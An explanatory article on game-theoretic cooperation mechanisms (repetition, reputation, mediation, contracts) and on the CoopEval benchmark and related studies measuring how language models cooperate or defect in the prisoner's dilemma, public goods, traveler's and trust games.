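# Mechanisms that change a game so that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium

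## Social dilemmas and what it takes to change them

A social dilemma is a game in which self-interested play leads to an outcome that everyone likes less than mutual cooperation. Examples include fishing fleets that empty a shared lake and two shops that undercut each other until neither earns much. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, explains such outcomes by the participants' incentives. Each participant understands the situation and chooses sensibly given what the others are doing, so clearer thinking alone will not solve the problem.

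Incentives can change, though. People have a reason to cooperate today if they will meet again next week, or if strangers can look up their past conduct. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such an addition to a game a cooperation mechanism. The mechanism leaves the players as selfish as before but changes the game so that they can sustain cooperation. The paper tests four such mechanisms on the same language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) in the same four dilemmas. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest of these dilemmas, and its simple numbers make it a good running example.

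### The prisoner's dilemma and its one equilibrium

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The payoff (or utility) is a number that stands for everything the player cares about in that outcome, so a player always prefers more of it. When all players choose at the same moment and only once, the game is in normal form. The prisoner's dilemma has two players with two actions each:

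| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In each cell, the first number is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If both players defect, each gets 1. If player 1 alone switches to cooperating, player 1's payoff falls to 0 and player 2's rises to 3. If both switch, each loses 1 and gains 2, ending at 2.

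Now take player 1's side. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better by 1 unit in either case, so player 1 doesn't even need a guess about player 2. Game theorists say that defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating. In symbols, write u_i for player i's payoff and a_−i for the actions of everyone except i. Action a strictly dominates action a′ for player i if

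u_i(a, a_−i) > u_i(a′, a_−i) for every possible a_−i.

An action a weakly dominates a′ if it never does worse than a′ and does better in at least one case. An action that dominates all of a player's other actions is a dominant action.

Many games have no dominant actions, and the standard tool for those is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. A strategy may be a single action or a lottery over actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone lowers their payoff from 1 to 0, while mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches alone raises theirs from 2 to 3. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even when lotteries are allowed. Both players strictly prefer mutual cooperation, which is therefore said to *Pareto-dominate* mutual defection.

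Most mechanisms turn this single simultaneous choice into a game with several stages, where a Nash equilibrium can rely on threats that a selfish player would not carry out. Suppose that after both players have moved, each sees what the other did and may give up 1 unit of payoff to reduce the other's by 3. Both players plan to cooperate and to punish a defector. A player who defects anyway gains 3, loses 3 and finishes with 0 instead of 2. Neither gains by defecting, so these plans form a Nash equilibrium. But after a defection, the player who cooperated has 0, and punishing would lower that to −1 with no later benefit, because the game is over. A selfish player would therefore not punish, and a selfish opponent knows this.

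*Subgame perfect equilibrium*, which the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, rules out such plans. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if everyone follows the plan. In the game with costly punishment, only mutual defection without punishment survives. This requirement matters for cooperation because almost every way of sustaining it relies on a threat against defectors, and a selfish player must be willing to carry out that threat.

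### Three harder dilemmas

The prisoner's dilemma is too simple to be the only test. Tewolde and colleagues add three games in which players reach the bad outcome in different ways.

The traveler's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994, offers more than two actions. In the CoopEval version two sellers each post a price of 2, 3, 4 or 5 dollars. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the dearer one, who has lost customers and must come down in a hurry, earns the lower price minus 2. Both sellers face the same choices, so it is enough to list what one of them earns:

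| A seller's own price | Rival posts 2 | Rival posts 3 | Rival posts 4 | Rival posts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Posts 2** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Posts 3** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Posts 4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **Posts 5** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Both sellers would like the prices to be 5 and 5. No price is dominant at the start, but 4 weakly dominates 5 because the two earn the same against a rival at 2 or 3, while 4 earns more against a rival at 4 (4 instead of 2) or at 5 (6 instead of 5). Both sellers can therefore rule out 5. Once they have, 3 weakly dominates 4, and once they rule out 4, 2 dominates 3. Both end at 2, the only Nash equilibrium. They cannot rule out 4 before 5, because against a rival at 5, a price of 4 earns 6 and a price of 3 earns only 5. Each step after the first also requires a further assumption about the rival: that the rival is rational, that the rival knows the first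 seller is rational, and so on.

The public goods game adds a player. Each of three players has 1 unit and either contributes it to a common pool or keeps it. The pool grows by half and the players split it equally, whoever paid in. With c_i equal to 1 for a contributor and 0 otherwise, player i earns

u_i = 1 − c_i + (1.5 / 3)(c_1 + c_2 + c_3).

A contributed unit is worth 1.5 to the group and only 0.5 to the person who gave it up.

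| How many of the other two contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Keeping is better by half a unit in every row, so it is strictly dominant, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma. The third player adds a different difficulty, because one free-rider can wipe out the contributors' whole gain. If two players contribute and one does not, the contributors earn 1 each, the same as if nobody had contributed. They cannot withhold from the free-rider alone, since whatever goes into the pool reaches everyone. Tewolde and colleagues mention Wikipedia and open-source software as real cases. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in laboratory experiments with people, contributions to such pools tend to start fairly high and then decline over repeated rounds.

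In the trust game, player 1 has already invested 1 dollar in player 2's business and holds another 4 dollars. Player 1 chooses whether to invest those 4 as well. The business multiplies all the money invested in it by four. Player 2, who can't see player 1's choice, decides whether to share the proceeds equally or keep them.

| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
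| **Player 1 holds back** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Keeping everything is strictly dominant for player 2, who gets 20 rather than 10 if player 1 invests and 4 rather than 2 if not. Player 1 has no dominant action, because investing is better if player 2 shares (10 against 6) and worse if not (0 against 4). Player 1 can work out that a selfish player 2 will never share, and so holds back, leaving each with 4. Since player 1 holds back only for fear that player 2 will keep everything, a mechanism that removed player 2's temptation to do so would also give player 1 a reason to invest.

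### What counts as a cooperation mechanism

Tewolde and colleagues set two conditions on a mechanism. It must not stop players from acting as they would in the base game, the one-shot game before any addition, and it must not create new units of utility. The first condition rules out fixing the prisoner's dilemma by banning defection. The second rules out giving 2 units from outside to anyone who cooperates, which would remove the dilemma because cooperating would earn 4 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, while defecting would earn 3 and 1. Players may still transfer payoff to each other.

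These conditions separate the project from *mechanism design*, the branch of economics in which a designer writes the rules of a game, such as an auction, from scratch so that selfish play produces the result the designer wants. A cooperation mechanism has to start from an existing dilemma and leave its actions in place. This gives the designer less freedom, and is probably closer to the position of someone who runs a marketplace where other people's software agents meet.

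Changing the game also differs from making the players kinder. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so a player who values each unit of the other's payoff at more than half a unit of their own will cooperate whatever the other does. Strictly speaking, such a player is no longer in a dilemma, because the payoffs in the table were supposed to include everything the player cares about. Researchers have tried to make language models kinder in this way with prompts that assign a generous persona and with further training on moral choices.

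In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a plain-language account of the project, Tewolde grants that this can help where the companies and users behind the models choose to do it. But he objects that in an open system, nobody can count on all of them to do so, and one kind player among selfish ones gets the 0 in the table. Kindness also may not survive pressure to score well. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that language models trained to reason at length tend to free-ride in public goods games. In CoopEval's tests, recent models mostly defected in dilemmas with no added mechanism, with or without reasoning.

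The argument is good for systems with many owners but weaker when a single company runs every agent, because that company can set all their goals and then hardly needs a mechanism.

### What the mechanisms can achieve in theory

Tewolde and colleagues study four mechanisms. *Repetition* has the same players meet repeatedly. *Reputation* gives players new partners each round and a record of how those partners have behaved. *Mediation* lets players delegate their choice to a third party that follows a rule announced in advance. A *contract* commits players to pay each other amounts that depend on what each one does. The paper's main theoretical result, Theorem 1, applies to all four mechanisms, even though they seem quite different.

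Let G be any normal-form game and s\* a Nash equilibrium of G. Let a be a combination of actions that every player strictly prefers to that equilibrium:

u_i(a) > u_i(s\*) for every player i.

Then adding mediation or contracts to G produces a game with a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players earn u(a). The same is true for repetition and reputation if the continuation probability δ, the chance after each round that another round follows, is high enough. For reputation, the record must also cover the past partners of one's partner, and their partners in turn. If players see only their partner's own history, Tewolde and colleagues can prove the weaker Nash version of the result but not subgame perfection.

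If every player prefers the combination of actions a to the base game's equilibrium s\*, each mechanism gives selfish players a way to reach a and stay there. It does so without relying on threats they wouldn't carry out. The combination a does not have to be an equilibrium of the base game, and in a social dilemma it isn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, s\* is mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each, and a is mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 2 each.

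Of the outcomes in the four tables, only full cooperation meets the requirement in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the trust game. In the public goods game, for instance, two contributors and a free-rider earn 1, 1 and 2. The contributors are no better off than under general defection, so the theorem does not cover that outcome. In the traveler's dilemma, three outcomes qualify, with both sellers at 3, both at 4 or both at 5. Any of the mechanisms could therefore support partial cooperation at 3 as well as full cooperation.

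The literature already contained proof ideas for each mechanism separately, many of them under the name *folk theorems*. Tewolde and colleagues bring them together in one theorem. It shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but the equilibrium in which everybody defects also remains.

### Talk, advice and one-sided commitment

A mechanism can easily satisfy both conditions without resolving the dilemma. For example, letting the players of the prisoner's dilemma talk before they choose removes no actions and adds no outside utility, but defection remains as attractive as before. Tewolde and colleagues list pre-play conversation, correlated recommendations and commitment by one player as widely available additions that are not cooperation mechanisms because they fail to resolve the dilemma.

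Economists use *cheap talk* for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. Such messages can still help people coordinate. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine two colleagues who want to eat together and need to pick one of several restaurants. If one says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the other can believe it for two reasons. The speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true, which Farrell and Rabin call self-signaling. The message is also self-committing, because a speaker who thinks the listener believes it has a reason to go there.

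In the prisoner's dilemma, the message "I will cooperate" fails both tests. It is not self-signaling, because the speaker wants the other player to believe it whatever the speaker intends to do, since a cooperating partner is worth 2 more units either way. It is also not self-committing, because a speaker who is sure of being believed still earns more by defecting. Even a listener who fully believed the message would do best to defect and earn 3.

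Farrell and Rabin also discuss an intermediate case, the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely catch rabbits alone. Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, so a promise to do it is self-committing, though not self-signaling. Robert Aumann argued that talk does nothing to help the hunters cooperate, while Farrell and Rabin suspect that it helps a good deal. Either way, the stag hunt has a cooperative equilibrium that talk might lead the players to, which the one-shot prisoner's dilemma lacks.

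People do not always behave like the players in this argument. Experiments cited in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) suggest that communication is among the strongest aids to cooperation in social dilemmas between humans. Farrell and Rabin, who knew of similar evidence, suggested that when stakes are moderate, people act as if cooperating with a cooperator carried a psychological reward. That reward would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game like the stag hunt, where talk can help players coordinate. If so, the players in the experiments have different payoffs from those in the table, and the theory still holds for players who do have the table's payoffs. Similarly, an evolutionary simulation in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) found that talk alone could not sustain cooperation in anonymous one-shot encounters when anyone was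 equally likely to meet anyone, but that it did promote cooperation once the population had a network structure.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this fairly directly in language models. The study gave each of nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a one-shot game, an action the model had supposedly announced in public, and the other players' announcements. Each model then chose in private, with instructions to maximise its own payout. The models departed from the announced action in about 56.6% of scenarios.

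That figure pools six games and includes departures that hurt nobody or even helped the group. On average, the models took available profitable departures 72.9% of the time when these did no harm to the group, and 38.4% of the time when they came at the group's expense. The experimenters also assigned the announcements, so the models were breaking promises they had not made themselves. Still, the 38.4% rate shows that the announcements did not reliably bind the models, and in the public goods game every profitable departure harms the group.

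*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played ten-round games with and without a one-sentence message before each round. Across four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the share of rounds in which a model switched its action fell from 63.8% without messages to 18.9% with them, and joint cooperation became more common. But the models did not know how many rounds they would play, and cooperation may already be an equilibrium in repeated games of this kind. The behaviour without messages was also strange. One model, Qwen 2.5, changed its action at every opportunity in 91.5% of its runs, which is hard to read as strategy of any kind. Messages seem to have steadied erratic players, but they did not change the payoff from defecting.

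*Correlated recommendations*, which Aumann proposed in 1974, use a third party that draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take. Players can ignore the advice, so it works only if following it is each player's best choice. For example, if a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, a coin flip can pick the event, and neither gains by going to the other one alone. Recommendations cannot sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because, even if a player told to cooperate learns something about what the other was told, defecting earns 1 unit more whether the other cooperates or defects. The mediators in CoopEval have more power than this adviser because they make the move for players who delegate to them.

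In *one-sided commitment*, one player, the leader, publicly binds itself to a strategy, and the other replies. Economists call this the Stackelberg model, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 book. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player's best reply is to defect whatever the leader commits to. The leader gets 0 if it commits to cooperating and 1 if it commits to defecting, so a selfish leader commits to defecting or makes no commitment. The public goods game has the same problem. A player who commits to contributing ends with 0.5, while the other two keep their units and end with 1.5 each.

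Tewolde and colleagues attribute all three failures to the defective action remaining dominant. This explanation is correct and sufficient for the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, but it does not hold for social dilemmas in general. Their own payoff table shows that player 1 in the trust game has no dominant action, and neither do the sellers in the traveler's dilemma.

Talk and recommendations still fail in those two games. No adviser can get a selfish player 2 to share, and player 1 can work that out. A seller won't follow advice to post a price of 5, because some lower price earns more whatever the rival is likely to do. Once 5 is ruled out, the same reasoning rules out 4, and then 3.

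Suppose instead that player 2 in the trust game can make a binding promise to share. Player 1 then invests, because investing yields 10 and holding back yields 6. Player 2 also gets 10, rather than 4, and so has reason to make the promise. Player 2 can still decline to promise and keep every original action, and the total payoff of 20 was already possible in the original game. One-sided commitment therefore meets both conditions and resolves the dilemma in this game. The result depends on who can commit. If player 1 made a binding promise to invest, player 2 would keep all 20 and player 1 would get nothing.

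The result changes if player 2 can commit to a lottery, as the Stackelberg model normally allows. If player 2 promises to share with probability 0.6, player 1 expects 6 from investing and 5.2 from holding back, so player 1 still invests and player 2 expects 14. Player 2 can lower the probability towards one half, where player 1 expects 5 and player 2 expects 15. Both still expect more than the 4 they started with, but most of the gain goes to the player who can commit.

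Committing to a lottery also helps in the traveler's dilemma. A seller who commits to a single price can never secure more than 2. If the seller instead commits to posting 5 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4, the rival's best reply is 4, which earns the rival an expected 5.2, compared with 5 from the next-best price. The committed seller then expects 2.8. Both sellers earn more than the 2 they would get without the commitment, though the committed seller still earns well below the 5 each would get from full cooperation.

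## How CoopEval tests the mechanisms, and what models do without one

Theorem 1 does not establish whether real players will find the cooperative equilibrium. CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tests this by keeping the games and players fixed and changing only the mechanism.

Language models make it practical to compare mechanisms using the same player, because a model can read the rules of each one in plain English. Earlier researchers had tested single mechanisms, often on programs that were written by hand or learned by trial and error. Such a program has to be built for one mechanism. A program for the repeated prisoner's dilemma can't read a contract, for example, so it is hard to say what "the same player" would be under both.

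### Players and match-ups

The benchmark uses five models in six configurations. Gemini 3 Flash appears twice, once with a medium amount of reasoning (Gemini-R) and once with none (Gemini-B). The other four are Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both with low reasoning, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a small Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. Chain-of-thought prompting achieves something similar without that training, by asking the model to think step by step and write the steps down. Every configuration except Gemini-B got such a prompt, so GPT-4o and Qwen wrote out their reasoning even though they aren't reasoning models.

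Each configuration plays with every other and with itself, so the six configurations can fill the two seats of the prisoner's dilemma in 36 ways and the three seats of the public goods game in 216. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of mechanism, game and line-up three times, which produced 8,586 decisions per configuration and more than 50,000 in all. Reputation is an exception because its players change partners every round and have no fixed line-up. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that three runs are too few to settle much about any one combination, and they base their findings on averages over many combinations.

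### What a model reads and returns

Each prompt lists the players, the actions and the points for every outcome, and includes the instruction "Your objective is to maximize your total points". To make the model think instead of recalling a textbook answer, the prompt doesn't name the game, and it calls the actions A0 and A1 rather than cooperate and defect.

The disguise is thin. In a sample response that the paper prints, Gemini-R identifies the game as a classic prisoner's dilemma. It does work out the answer as well, though. Let p be its own probability of cooperating and q the other player's. Its expected payoff is

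E = p · 2q + (1 − p) · (3q + 1 − q) = 2q + 1 − p.

Gemini-R has no influence over q, and the payoff falls as p rises, so it sets p to 0.

Models answer with a percentage for each action, and the experimenters' software picks an action at random using those percentages. This avoids a problem found in earlier work, that language models are bad at acting randomly even when they try to.

The prompt describes the base game and then the mechanism's rules. For repetition and reputation, it also includes a record of recent rounds. Mediation and contracts need an extra stage in which the players design the mediator or contract. Each player writes a proposal, and then all players mark every proposal they approve of. Only the proposal with the most approvals takes effect, with ties broken at random. Tewolde and colleagues considered keeping all the proposals available, but players would have struggled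 to settle on the same one when several were similar.

### Fifteen rounds, weighted

Under repetition and reputation, the models are told that there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, so δ is 0.8. Deciding at random after each round whether to continue would add noise to the results, because one match in five would stop after a single round while a few would run past twenty.

Every match lasts 15 rounds, and later rounds count for less. Round 1 has weight 1, round 2 has weight 0.8, round 3 has weight 0.64 and so on, matching the chance that the game described to the models reaches each round. Suppose a player defects against a cooperator in round 1, and both players defect from then on. The defector earns 3 in round 1 and 1 in each of the other 14 rounds. The plain average is 1.13, but the weighted average is 1.41 because the first round carries about a fifth of the total weight.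 Tewolde and colleagues criticise recent studies for using the plain average, since those studies score a different game from the one they describe to the models. Stopping at round 15 introduces an error of at most 4.2% of the range of payoffs in the base game.

### One scale for four games

A payoff of 4 is the worst symmetric result in the trust game and a good one in the traveler's dilemma. To average across games, CoopEval converts payoffs to a normalised score:

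score = (payoff − payoff when all defect) / (payoff when all cooperate − payoff when all defect).

The score is 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means subtracting 1 from the payoff. A single player's score can fall outside this range, since someone who defects against a cooperator earns 3 and scores 2, while the cooperator earns 0 and scores −1.

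In the prisoner's dilemma, each act of cooperation adds 1 to the pair's total, so the average score across all players equals the share of choices that were cooperative. The same holds in the public goods game. In the trust game, the average score equals the share of cases in which player 1 invested, because player 2's choice only divides the money.

### Three ways to rate a model

A model's result in these games depends on whom it plays. CoopEval reports three measures, each with a different assumption about the opponents. The measures differ even in a toy population of two models, one that always cooperates and one that always defects, playing the prisoner's dilemma with no mechanism.

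*Mean* is the average payoff when all models are equally common. The defector earns 3 against the cooperator and 1 against a copy of itself, for a mean of 2. The cooperator earns 0 against the defector and 2 against a copy of itself, for a mean of 1.

A model's *fitness* is the payoff it would earn against the population left after a period of selection, even if the model itself has almost vanished by then. CoopEval simulates users switching to models that earn more, using 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. Each step multiplies a model's share of the population by e^(0.1 × payoff) and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. In the toy population, the defector always earns 1 more than the cooperator, so the ratio of defectors to cooperators grows by about 10.5% per step. The defector's share rises from 50% to 52.5% after one step and to over 99% after fifty. In the final population, the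 defector's fitness is 1 and the cooperator's is 0. The defector's payoff has dropped from 2 to 1 because there are almost no cooperators left to exploit.

*Deviation ratings*, a method that Marris and colleagues published in 2025, use a lottery over line-ups, each of which assigns one model to each user. Before the draw, a user may accept whatever the lottery assigns or insist on a particular model. If no user gains on average by insisting, the lottery is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The method searches for the lottery that makes insisting as unattractive as possible, and it rates a model higher the less a user would lose by insisting on it. In the toy population, the only coarse correlated equilibrium always assigns the defector to both users. A user loses nothing by insisting on the defector but loses 1 by insisting on the cooperator, so the defector ranks first.

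The advantage of this method is that adding copies of a model doesn't distort the ratings. If a second always-defecting model joins the toy population, the cooperator's mean payoff falls from 1 to 0.67 and the defector's from 2 to 1.67, though neither has changed its behaviour. Their deviation ratings stay the same. This matters for CoopEval because two of its six models are versions of Gemini 3 Flash.

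CoopEval applies neither fitness nor deviation ratings to reputation, since both require results for fixed line-ups.

### What the models do without a mechanism

With no mechanism in place, the average normalised score is 0.072. The scores are low in all four games:

| Game | All defect | All cooperate | Average payoff | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 2 | 1.097 | 0.097 |
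| **Public goods game** | 1 | 1.5 | 1.017 | 0.034 |
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 2 | 5 | 2.185 | 0.062 |
| **Trust game** | 4 | 10 | 4.556 | 0.093 |

The five more recent configurations nearly always defected, and in most cases did so every time. Only GPT-4o cooperated with any regularity, about half the time in three of the games and about 20% in the public goods game.

GPT-4o alone can account for almost all of the cooperation in the table. If GPT-4o is one player in six and cooperates half the time in the prisoner's dilemma, while the rest never do, the score is 0.083, close to the 0.097 observed. If it cooperates 20% of the time in the public goods game, and the rest again never do, the score is 0.033, close to the 0.034 observed.

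The results by model follow the same logic:

| Configuration | Mean | Fitness | Rank by deviation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 0.143 | 0.021 | 3.1 |
| **Gemini-B** | 0.133 | −0.060 | 3.0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0.111 | −0.026 | 3.0 |
| **Qwen3 30B** | 0.090 | −0.061 | 3.8 |
| **Gemini-R** | 0.085 | −0.020 | 2.8 |
| **GPT-4o** | −0.132 | −0.335 | 5.4 |

(The ranks are averages over games and runs, with 1 the best. Six equal models would each get 3.5.)

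The recent models score above 0 because they sometimes defect while GPT-4o cooperates. A player who always defects in the prisoner's dilemma earns 1 against each of five defectors and an average of 2 against a partner who cooperates half the time, which makes 1.167 overall. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-B both averaged exactly that. Selection then removes GPT-4o, and with it the gains from exploiting it, so the population's average score falls from 0.072 to 0.021. The remaining 0.021 may be noise, because it comes entirely from the trust game, where the average was 4.5 instead of 4 with a standard error of 0.5. The other three games ended exactly at the payoff for everyone defecting.

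In some of its responses, GPT-4o works out that one action is dominant but still submits a lottery to "stay unpredictable", so kindness doesn't explain its behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 mark which of 15 kinds of justification appeared in the models' written reasoning. Without a mechanism, hardly any responses appealed to trust or group welfare, and the few that did came from Gemini-R.

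In the stag hunt, which CoopEval includes as a check, cooperation is already an equilibrium of the base game, and selection raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 5 without any mechanism. This suggests that selection favours whichever strategy does well against the current population, which is defection in the four dilemmas but not in the stag hunt.

Later models behave the same way. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) ran the one-shot prisoner's dilemma again on nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Eight defected essentially every time, while GPT-4o again mixed cooperation and defection. The study shares two authors with CoopEval and leans towards cheaper models, so it would still be useful for another group to test the most expensive ones.

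### Does reasoning make models defect?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), an earlier study, attributed low cooperation in language models to reasoning. Its title comes from a 2012 experiment in which people who decided quickly gave more to a common pool than people who took their time. Other researchers dispute what that experiment shows about human behaviour, but Li and Shirado wanted to know whether language models show the same pattern.

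The first experiment tested GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game with four players. When it answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its contributions fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. In one of the five-step trials, the model's last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the prompt had not told it to pursue self-interest.

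They then compared models from four developers with and without reasoning, in 100 trials per game:

| Model | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 95 | 96 |
| **o1 (reasoning)** | 16 | 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 96 | 100 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning)** | 3 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 3 | 23 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning)** | 0 | 0 |
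| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 100 | 99 |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning)** | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the gap varied greatly. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating even when it reasoned. Reasoning seems to push models towards defection, but in this table the developer matters about as much.

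Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, and GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on. Groups made up only of o1 earned 740 points on average, while groups made up only of GPT-4o earned 3,932. Free-riding put o1 ahead of its groupmates but reduced what the group earned, much as in the toy population under selection.

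Li and Shirado suggest that models' first response is generous because developers train them on human feedback that rewards cooperative answers. They trace reasoning techniques partly to programs for beating people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and wonder whether models picked up a competitive outlook from these techniques. This is a guess that their experiments don't test.

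CoopEval's baseline departs from this pattern because Gemini-B and Qwen also defect, though neither is a reasoning model. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text produced by earlier reasoning models, so even models that answer immediately have learned to defect. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Qwen wrote out its reasoning step by step, which was enough to cut GPT-4o's cooperation sharply in Li and Shirado's test. Gemini-B is therefore the only configuration in CoopEval that defected without writing out its reasoning.

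### The instruction to maximise points

The models may defect in the baseline simply because the experimenters told them to earn as many points as they could.

The results for GPT-4o give this some support. Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma uses CoopEval's payoffs multiplied by 100. Each player either keeps 100 points or gives them to the partner, who receives 200. But Li and Shirado set no goal in their prompt and describe preferable strategies as uncertain. GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time in their game and about half the time in CoopEval. Li and Shirado also describe the actions as giving and keeping, instead of labeling them A0 and A1 as CoopEval does, and they didn't ask for written reasoning in this game. The instruction may therefore explain only part of the drop.

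Tewolde and colleagues justify the instruction with the standard assumption that payoffs include everything a player cares about. They call their approach "morality-agnostic" because it tests whether mechanisms work on selfish players; testing for goodwill would require a different prompt.

This answer is convincing for the purpose of comparing mechanisms. If the models had cooperated out of goodwill in the base game, a mechanism could have improved little, and we could not have told whether players were responding to its incentives. A baseline near 0 makes any later rise easier to interpret. The instruction is also realistic for many uses, since a company that sends an agent to negotiate a purchase will probably ask it for the best price.

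The baseline is weaker evidence of how models behave when left to themselves. Li and Shirado's results are more informative on this, though mixed. With no instruction to maximise anything, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and both DeepSeek models still defected most of the time, so the instruction isn't necessary for defection. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost always, even with extended thinking, while its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected under CoopEval's instruction. Both the model and the prompt changed between those two results, so running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CoopEval's games with only that instruction removed would show which made the difference.

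## Repeating the game with the same partner

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 unit by defecting against a cooperator and faces no later penalty. If the same two players will probably meet again, the partner can respond by defecting in later rounds, and the resulting losses may exceed the 1 unit gained. Whether they do depends on δ, the chance after each round that another round follows.

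### The grim-trigger condition

The simplest plan for making defection costly is *grim trigger*. A player who follows it cooperates until someone defects, and then defects in every later round. Suppose both players follow it in the running example. If they keep cooperating, each expects a total of

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns 3 in this round and 1 in each later round, since both players defect from then on:

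3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when the first total is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

The defector gains 1 in the current round, loses 1 in every later round, and can expect δ / (1 − δ) later rounds. At δ = 1/2 that is one round, so the gain and the expected loss cancel out. At CoopEval's value of 0.8 it is four rounds, so the defector expects to lose 3 overall.

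The threat is also credible, because after a defection each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply is to defect as well. Grim trigger is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues use this strategy to prove Theorem 1 for repetition.

The same comparison works for the other dilemmas. Let G be the most a player can gain by defecting once, and L the amount that player loses in each later round when everyone returns to the base game's equilibrium. Cooperation holds if G ≤ L · δ / (1 − δ), or

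δ ≥ G / (G + L).

| Game | Gain from defecting once (G) | Loss in each later round (L) | Smallest δ | Loss over three rounds at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traveler's dilemma** | 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 5.9 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.95 |
| **Public goods game** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.98 |
| **Trust game (player 2)** | 10 | 6 | 5/8 | 11.7 |

The traveler's dilemma has the lowest threshold because a seller who undercuts a price of $5 earns only $1 extra and then loses $3 in every later round. The trust game has the highest threshold. Only player 2's incentives matter in that game, because player 1 gains nothing by holding back from a partner who shares.

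The last column of the table covers a three-round punishment because CoopEval shows players only the last three rounds. Under that punishment, the defector loses L · (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512), or 1.952 times L, which exceeds the gain from defecting in all four games. Tewolde and colleagues call their settings "comfortably sufficient", which is fair for three of the games but generous for trust, where player 2 would gain 10 and lose 11.7. With a two-round punishment, player 2 would lose only 8.6, too little to deter defection.

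Three rounds is a minimum, though. A player who cooperates only when the visible record contains nothing but cooperation will keep defecting, because three rounds of mutual defection fill the record. Player 2's expected loss is then 24. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium when the record is limited, but they do not prove that it is subgame perfect.

### Why a known last round matters

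Suppose both players know that the game ends after round 15. Both defect in round 15 because there are no later rounds to affect. Nothing they do in round 14 can change that, so they defect in round 14 too, and the same argument, called *backward induction*, applies to every earlier round. A random ending blocks the argument because no round is certain to be the last. This is why CoopEval's prompts include an 80% chance of continuing and leave out round 15.

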